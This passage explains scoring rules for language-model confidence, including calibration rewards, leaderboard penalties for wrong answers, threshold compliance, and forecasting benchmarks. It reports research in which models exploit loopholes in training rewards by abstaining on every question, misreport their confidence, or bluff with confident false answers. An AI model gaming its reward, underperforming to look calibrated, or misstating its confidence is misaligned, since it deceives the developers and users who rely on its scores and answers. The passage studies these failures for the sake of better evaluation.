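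Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a task designed to expose the problem. They showed a model up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and asked it to predict the next draw. The instructions let the model answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. The probability of the right answer was usually well below 65%, so according to the table, training should lead the model to give up.

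After training on 10,000 examples, the model with the logarithmic reward answered −1 almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. Its Brier loss and calibration error were also zero. The model trained with the Brier reward predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a Brier loss of 0.22 and a calibration error of 0.02.

The collapse did not occur in a more realistic test. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that a model answers from supplied paragraphs, the logarithmic version was 59.5% accurate, close to the Brier version's 62.1%. Damani and colleagues believe the outcome depends on the questions and the size of the model.

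When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier loss alone, its accuracy on the same questions did collapse, from 63% to zero. In another version, they used the Brier reward to train only the part of the response after the answer, where the model discussed and stated its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. Separating the two parts of the response therefore also prevents the collapse, although the combined reward gave a lower calibration error, 0.03.

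On HotpotQA, the model trained with the combined reward was only about one point less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone, which scored 63.0% but had a calibration error of 0.37. On six other question sets that neither model had trained on, the combined reward produced an average accuracy of 56.2% and a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 53.9% and 0.46 for correctness alone. An error of 0.21 is still large, so much of the improvement in calibration did not transfer to unfamiliar questions.

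One of the six sets also shows how calibration error can make a model look better than it is. All the models answered about 90% of the commonsense questions in that set correctly. The model trained on correctness alone stated between 85% and 100% confidence on nearly every question in every set, so it looked well calibrated on this one. An evaluator who tested it only on this set could have missed its overconfidence.

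### Conditions for a reward that cannot be exploited

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards have this protection in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Together, the two rewards form a strictly proper rule for the stated confidence.
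- The highest expected reward rises with the probability of being right, so a better answer always pays.

They then prove that two checks are enough. First, the slopes of f and g must satisfy

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c,

with both sides negative for every c between 0 and 1. For the reward of Damani and colleagues, both sides equal −2. This condition makes the expected reward rise as the stated confidence approaches the true probability from either side.

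Second, at zero confidence, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one. The highest expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). As confidence increases, f rises and g falls, so this gap is smallest at zero confidence, and if it isn't negative there, the highest expected reward never falls as p increases.

Correctness minus the Brier loss only just passes the second check, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. It fails if the Brier loss has any greater weight. The logarithmic score fails at every weight if confidence can approach 0, because the penalty for a right answer then grows without limit. A small weight and a minimum confidence can make it safe. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of models trained on correctness alone.

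The random threshold that turned a doctor's penalties into the Brier loss also helps explain the reward of Damani and colleagues. Suppose a threshold t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the model's confidence is above t, it gains 2(1 − t) for a right answer or loses 2t for a wrong one. If its confidence is below t, it gets nothing. Averaged over all thresholds, this reward equals correctness minus the Brier loss. Low confidence can spare the model a penalty but never earns it anything, so the model can't gain from a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the weak form of their conditions is a mixture of these threshold rewards, plus constants that never favour a wrong answer.

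### Measures that favour the worst model

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards mainly on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, using two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of reading questions. Training on the Brier loss alone or the logarithmic score alone reduced accuracy to about 0.01% or less on all four sets, with a calibration error of about 0.005 each time. On one of the mathematics sets, training on correctness minus the Brier loss gave an accuracy of 66.8% and a calibration error of 0.024. An evaluator selecting by calibration error would therefore have chosen a model that answered almost no questions correctly.

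Models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted 0 to about 0.005 to avoid infinite logarithms. A model that always answered wrongly with a confidence of 0 therefore had a calibration error of about 0.005 instead of 0.

The earlier examples of constant forecasts showed that calibration error can favour an uninformative forecaster, but the Brier loss exposed those forecasters. It does not expose these models. The pattern is clearest on a version of HotpotQA from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the relevant passages for each question:

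| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss | Average of correctness minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | −0.128 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.168 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.000 |

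From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy falls while calibration error and Brier loss improve. The area under the ROC curve also improves, from 0.75 for correctness minus the Brier loss to 0.97 for correctness plus the logarithmic score.

This is consistent with the result that a strictly proper rule ranks the true probabilities first, because that result applies to forecasters of the same events. Here each model forecasts whether its own answers are correct, which is trivially easy for a model that always answers wrongly. The last column avoids this problem by also counting correct answers. It ranks the model trained on correctness minus the Brier loss first and penalises the overconfident model in the top row.

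Partial failures could be harder for a developer to notice than a total collapse. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training even while a model gives up on some questions. Doubling the weight on the Brier loss lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% when both relevant passages were present, and from 20% to 10% when both were missing. The incentive to give up is strongest on hard questions, as the expected rewards imply.

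Some of the wrong answers were responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These responses replaced some correct answers, though a developer might still welcome them when the necessary passages are missing. In a test of another small model, Qwen 3 4B, on questions with both passages missing, an automated judge classed 66% of responses as abstentions after training on correctness plus the logarithmic score, and 25% after training on correctness minus the Brier loss. Accuracy on these questions was 11% with the logarithmic score and 19% with the Brier loss, so some of the extra abstentions were on questions the model could have answered.

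The theory identifies rewards that leave a loophole but doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit it, a question Tan and colleagues leave to future work. With twice the Brier loss in its reward, Qwen 2.5 3B kept 67% accuracy on one mathematics set but fell to 0.02% on the other. With the logarithmic score, Qwen 3 4B reached 79% on that second set, its highest accuracy under any reward, although frequent formatting failures make that comparison unreliable.

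Rewards that meet all of Tan and colleagues' conditions can still produce different levels of confidence. One of them, Overconfidence-1000, is strictly proper but penalizes misreporting very little. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and states 70%, it loses about 0.005 in expected reward, compared with 0.04 when the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss. On the first mathematics set, the model trained with Overconfidence-1000 stated an average confidence 18 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 2 points for the model trained with correctness minus the Brier loss. Training may therefore fall well short of producing honest reports when misreporting barely lowers the expected reward.

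### Five strictly proper rewards on the same forecasts

Turtel and colleagues compared strictly proper rewards on forecasts of real events. The questions determine which events a model forecasts, so it cannot improve its score by answering wrongly. Differences between the trained models therefore come from the rewards and from randomness in training.

The researchers built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 of the questions and kept 965 for testing. For each question, the model received only summaries of news published before a cutoff date, then reasoned in writing and stated a probability.

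They trained five versions, changing only the reward. Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, another standard strictly proper rule, and two rules from a family with adjustable weights on the possible decision thresholds. One of these, Beta(2,8), gives most weight to low probabilities. The other, Beta(8,8), gives most weight to probabilities near one half. These are the results for five forecasts per question:

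| Reward used in training | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

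Among the five trained models, training on the measure used for selection did not always give the best result on that measure. The model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier loss, and the model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and calibration error. But each of the other three models was beaten on its own rule by one of these two, and the Beta(8,8) model did worst of all five on the Beta(8,8) score.

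The top two models differ in Brier loss by only 0.0005. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would lose that much by misstating each one by about 2 percentage points. Training on either score improved the Brier loss by about 0.021, roughly forty times as much. The 95% confidence interval for each improvement extends about 0.01 either way and accounts only for chance in the choice of test questions. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so chance in the training could also have produced the 0.0005 difference.

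Turtel and colleagues checked this by training three new models on each of the two scores. The three trained on the Brier score had Brier losses from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times as large as the original gap. The order also reversed, with an average Brier loss of 0.1651 for the models trained on the logarithmic score and 0.1662 for those trained on the Brier score. So there is no good evidence that training on the Brier score gives a lower Brier loss than training on the logarithmic score.

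The evidence that training on the logarithmic reward gives better logarithmic scores is somewhat stronger. All three models trained on it had better logarithmic scores than all three trained on the Brier score, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the rewards made no difference. The models trained on the logarithmic reward also had a lower average calibration error, at 0.043 against 0.066, though the two groups overlapped.

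The ranking also depended on how the researchers collected forecasts. The Beta(2,8) model had the lowest Brier loss when they took one forecast per question, but when they took the median of five, the model trained on the Brier score did best even on the logarithmic score.

Averaging may help the model trained on the Brier score because its errors differ from those of the model trained on the logarithmic score. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into lower bias, more information and less random noise. Training on the Brier score added more information, while training on the logarithmic score reduced noise more. The same contrast appeared in the repeated runs. Averaging several forecasts from the same model removes much of the noise, so the extra information should matter more. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model and one set of questions.

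The comparison also used the same training settings for every reward, although the rewards have different scales and might need different settings. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much text per forecast as the spherical one, so the five versions did not all use the same amount of computing. The Beta(8,8) model's poor result may be due as much to these settings as to the rule.

Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that training on such questions improves forecasts, but less reason to favour one scoring rule over another. The paper also reports the repeated runs that weaken its headline comparison. The affiliation is therefore a better reason for caution about the gain from training than about the differences between the rewards.

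The results are mostly reassuring for an evaluator who wants to train on one rule and select by another. When the events were fixed and both rules were strictly proper, choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores made only a small difference here. The collapses Tan and colleagues found occurred when the models' own answers determined the events.

### Training on a judge's probabilities

Other work from late 2026 deliberately uses one rule to shape the probabilities and a different measure of success. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems without using the correct answers in training. The reward was a larger judge model's estimate of the probability that each answer was right. They measured success by accuracy against the reference answers.

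If the judge is calibrated, the average reward equals the average accuracy, which is the measure of success. To bring the judge close to calibration, Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted its probabilities using the logarithmic score on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

Calibration alone would not make the judge useful. A judge that gave every answer the same probability could be perfectly calibrated, but every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report calibration error when they compare judges on fixed data, but rely on the Brier and logarithmic scores to decide the comparison.

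The trained model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the reference answers gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave about 72.9%, so most of the gain came from the judge's probabilities. The judge did less well when training used only problems that the original model mostly failed. It gave answers to those problems an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on those problems with the judge gave 74.1% accuracy, against 75.3% with the reference answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the judge.

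In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model developed at the software company Softplan to route court documents to the right office. They train its probabilities with strictly proper scoring rules. They report that a first version, trained on real legal documents, agreed with the company's existing classifier on 91% of new documents. Agreement is a form of accuracy, so it does not show how good the probabilities are. It also counts as an error any document that the new model routes correctly but the old classifier gets wrong.

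## Accuracy leaderboards and telling language models how errors are scored

Developers and users often compare finished language models on leaderboards that rank them by accuracy on public tests. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still confidently state falsehoods, an error known as hallucination. They want test designers to penalize wrong answers and tell the model how large the penalty is.

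### Why guessing pays

If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always beats abstaining in this way, whatever the model believes, because if one of a finite number of possible answers is correct, at least one of them must have a positive probability.

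Using accuracy to decide a forecaster's contract did no harm when her pay depended on her Brier score, because she had to make a call on every event. Likewise, a model that must give both an answer and a probability can give its best answer and report only 20% confidence in it without lowering its accuracy. But if the model can express doubt only by answering "I don't know", it loses its 20% chance of a point when it does so.

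### What public tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards. Nine of them, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user should get 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

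OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, shows how accuracy can hide a large difference between models. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse their order. With a one-point penalty, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4, both worse than a model that always abstained.

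Developers could add a separate test that penalizes false answers, but Kalai and colleagues think the many accuracy tests would drown it out. Suppose a developer cares about a model's average score on ten tests, and the model treats them all alike. Nine tests score accuracy, and the tenth also deducts 3 points for each error. The average gain from answering a question is then

p − 0.1 × 3 × (1 − p),

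which is positive whenever p is above 23%. On the tenth test alone, answering would pay only above 75%. To bring the average up to that standard, the tenth test would need a penalty of 30 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the established tests themselves to change.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns zero. Answering has an expected score of

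p − λ(1 − p).

This is zero when p equals λ/(1 + λ). Setting that equal to t gives the penalty

λ = t/(1 − t).

When t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2 points, but their formula gives 3. A model that is 90% sure then expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and does better to abstain. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. Setting t to zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

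The rule is only weakly proper, since a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both do best by answering. It resembles the weighted errors that gave a doctor a reason to make an honest call at a 10% threshold. Averaging such rules over all thresholds produced one of the training rewards in the previous section.

Selecting models by accuracy can undo the effect of the penalty. Suppose a developer trains a model with the 3-point penalty, but each correct answer on a leaderboard is worth a further k points to the developer. Answering then earns the developer more points on average than abstaining whenever p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 3/(4 + k). If k is 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%, and if k is 5, it falls to 33%. A developer who adjusts training to do well on the leaderboard therefore has a reason to weaken the penalty.

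Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, reports that Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. According to the notes, a model scored this way still gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. A fixed penalty also treats all errors alike, they add, although getting an elevator's capacity wrong is worse than misdefining an acronym.

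### Stating the penalty

Kalai proposes addressing both problems with an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the prompt. The evaluator can add a sentence to each question telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores zero.

If the evaluator keeps the penalty secret, the score mixes what a model knows with how well it guesses the grader's preferences. Suppose three models have exactly the same knowledge. On a test of 100 questions, each has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on another 30, and a 20% chance on the last 30. They differ only in when they choose to answer. These are their expected total scores:

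| When the model answers | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Above 50% confidence | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Above 75% confidence | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each model scores highest under one of the penalties. If the test stated the penalty and all three models used it to decide when to answer, they would tie every time. A model that assigned equal probability to penalties of 0 and 3 would do best by answering only when its confidence was above 60%, which is the wrong threshold for either penalty.

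Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold also makes it less important for evaluators to agree on one. A single model could then be the best at every threshold, which would otherwise be possible only for a model that was always right. A model has what they call "behavioral calibration" if it answers exactly when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, without asking it to state a probability.

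Horokh and Rizzo describe a case study on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. The researchers tested a simple remedy for hallucination: asking each question twice and abstaining if the two answers disagreed. This reduced false answers, but it lowered the models' scores under a closed rubric, which does not state the scoring, and raised them only under an open rubric that gave partial credit for abstaining. A developer selecting by the closed test would therefore have rejected the remedy.

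All four models also abstained more often once the prompt mentioned partial credit. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that when t was 0.75 or 0.9 in the version Kalai and colleagues published in 2026, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. At a t of 0.75, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct, so they were still answering too often.

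### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model might abstain more under an open rubric just because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon, an independent researcher, tested this in November 2026 on 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B). The prompt stated the rule in a form Kalai and colleagues had used, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t. This form creates the same incentives as a penalty for wrong answers because it only rescales the scores and adds a constant.

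In half of the conditions, Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average shares of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, models abstained slightly less often when errors were penalized more heavily. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold t fixed at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permitting the model to abstain without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

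Moon also looked for decisions that contradict one another. If a model follows the rule and its confidence does not depend on the threshold, it will never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did it on 40%.

These failures could arise because the models do not know how likely they are to be right. Moon therefore showed them their earlier answers, each with a stated probability of being correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that followed the rule would give a 70% answer when the threshold t was 0.5 and withhold it when t was 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means perfect compliance and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

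Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when the prompt included the added line and the models had to decide about their own answers with no probability supplied, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points. Being able to compare a given probability with a threshold was not enough for them to apply the threshold themselves.

The small models could provide useful information about their own reliability. Moon asked each one whether its answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a t of 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the added line instead of this procedure, the models answered only 7%. The advantage depended on using suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon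 fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the procedure scored worse at a t of 0.75 than always abstaining.

The experiment covers short factual questions and models far smaller than the leading ones. In Kalai and colleagues' case study, leading models did abstain more as t rose. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a high abstention rate shows a model is following a stated rule. Moon recommends that evaluators also report whether a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers. The models' insensitivity to the numbers also differs from the results of the urn experiments, where people misreported more when they saw the payment numbers.

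### Training models to follow the threshold

Developers could train models to respond to stated penalties instead of relying on the prompt. Moon tried this with OLMo 3, using examples that stated a threshold t of 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, which was not in the training examples. It should have answered more questions at the lower threshold. A second version, trained at four thresholds, did better, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

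The behavior both versions had learned was fragile. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions they answered at a t of 0.75 rose to about 93%, up from 1% for the first version.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 − t for a correct answer, lost t for a wrong one, and got zero for abstaining. These scores are the penalty rule's scores multiplied by 1 − t. The researchers trained the model at thresholds (t) of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions.

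They compared this with a version whose prompts stated the same thresholds but whose reward always used 0.75. They also tested two methods that left the answering model unchanged and filtered its answers. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was true, after calibration, and the other used a separately trained selector. These are the averages over the two test thresholds, with the error rates pooled:

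| Method | Score | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained with the stated penalty | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Filter using the model's own estimate | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – |

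The selector gave more answers than the filter and made fewer errors among them in all three training runs. The difference between the two rewards varied so much across runs that it could be due to chance. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points in the model trained with the stated penalty and 2.2 points in the model trained with a fixed penalty. So there is no sign that varying the penalty taught the model to respond to it.

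Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle in the training method. As in the earlier experiments with stated confidence, training compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question. If every response in the group is an answer, a correct one earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold t. Changing t shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and the comparison removes that shift. The model can learn directly about the penalty for errors only from groups that include both answers and abstentions.

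Training with penalties still made the model bluff much less often. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to maximize accuracy, with no credit for abstaining, and another with the penalty. They then scored both with the penalty, at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. On TriviaQA, the version trained for accuracy averaged −0.133 and the version trained with the penalty averaged 0.034. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the averages were −0.347 and −0.037, so even the version trained with the penalty did worse than always abstaining. A developer who trains for accuracy and then selects models by a penalized test can therefore expect poor results.

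Penalties also increase the effect of grading errors on scores. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct answers that this method had marked wrong. They had not sampled the responses at random, so 40 out of 150 does not estimate the method's overall error rate. Under accuracy scoring, rejecting a correct answer lowers a model's score by 1 point. With a t of 0.75, it lowers the score by 4 points, because the model loses the point it earned and also receives a 3-point penalty. If a grader rejected one correct answer in ten, a model that was 80% sure would have a 72% chance of credit, which is below t, so it should abstain.

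### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that grading without a penalty for errors pushes models and their developers to attempt every question. Its own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives refusals zero, for a net score between −100 and 100. Because a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%.

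The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The article reports rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models in late 2025.

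The rate alone would be a poor way to choose a model, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In results from September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%, but it gives wrong answers to only 10% of all questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 50%, but it gives wrong answers to 40% of all questions.

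The rankings by accuracy and by net score also differed in September. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44 to Claude Fable 5.1's 43. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered, a hallucination rate of about 73%. Its net score depends heavily on the penalty. With 3 points deducted per error instead of 1, it would have scored about −5, slightly worse than always abstaining.

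### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at that stage, even if the text contains no errors. Their argument about tests is meant to explain why later training does not remove these errors.

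A leaderboard score does not change a finished model, so leaderboards can encourage guessing only through developers' choices, such as training for accuracy or releasing the model that scores best. The survey of ten tests shows that developers have an incentive to make these choices, but not how strongly they respond to it. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%, although both developers faced accuracy leaderboards, so other choices by developers must also matter.

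The incentive to guess is also very weak for some of the most striking errors. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing on 1,000 such questions adds fewer than three correct answers on average. That would hardly change a model's place on a leaderboard, yet models still invent birthdays. The incentive is much stronger on multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A model might learn to guess on these tests and then guess on other questions too, but the survey does not test this.

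Better incentives would also leave some false answers in place. Terven and colleagues point out that models give wrong answers by reproducing common misconceptions as well as by guessing. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer would still be expected to answer under a rule with a 75% confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, so a long biography with one wrong date would count the same as one that was mostly invented.

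### How AI forecasting benchmarks rank models

Forecasting tests avoid the problem of abstention if they require a probability for every question. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a prominent example. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, says the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of events, economic figures and prices. The benchmark ranks models by a "Brier Index", on which a perfect score is 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

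Leaving aside an adjustment for difficulty, the index is

100 × (1 − √average Brier loss).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that converting average loss to an index does not change the ranking, because a lower average loss always gives a higher index. A reader objected that for a single question the formula reduces to the absolute error, which is not strictly proper. The institute accepted the correction and published an addendum explaining why it does not affect the ranking.

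The organisers average the losses before taking the square root, and this order matters. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening. Honest forecasts of 70% earn about 54, and forecasts of 100% earn about 45. If the organisers instead calculated an index for each question and then averaged, the honest forecasts would earn 58 and the forecasts of 100% would earn 70, as under the linear score.

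Adjusting for difficulty makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. The benchmark subtracts this from the forecaster's Brier loss. A forecaster cannot change the market's error, so subtracting it gives them no reason to misreport. The benchmark then adds a constant, 0.0769, before taking the square root.

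A model that copied the market price would have an adjusted loss of zero and an index of about 72.3 on these questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model adds anything to the market price should therefore compare its market score with 72.3, not with the 50 that an uninformed guess would get. A group of superforecasters scored 75.6.

The overall score is the average of the results on market questions and database questions. The superforecasters had 57 market questions with known outcomes and 521 database questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each database question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it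 sells superforecasters' services, but the point is sound, since a strictly proper score gives each forecaster a reason to be honest but doesn't ensure that scores on different questions are comparable.

Other forecasting benchmarks still put accuracy first. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) asked models about past events, limited them to information from before a chosen date, and collected an answer and a probability for each question. The main results report accuracy, and an appendix gives the Brier and logarithmic scores. Access to a search tool raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%, averaged over six models. Chi and colleagues also found that the models struggled to turn good evidence into calibrated probabilities, a weakness that accuracy cannot measure.
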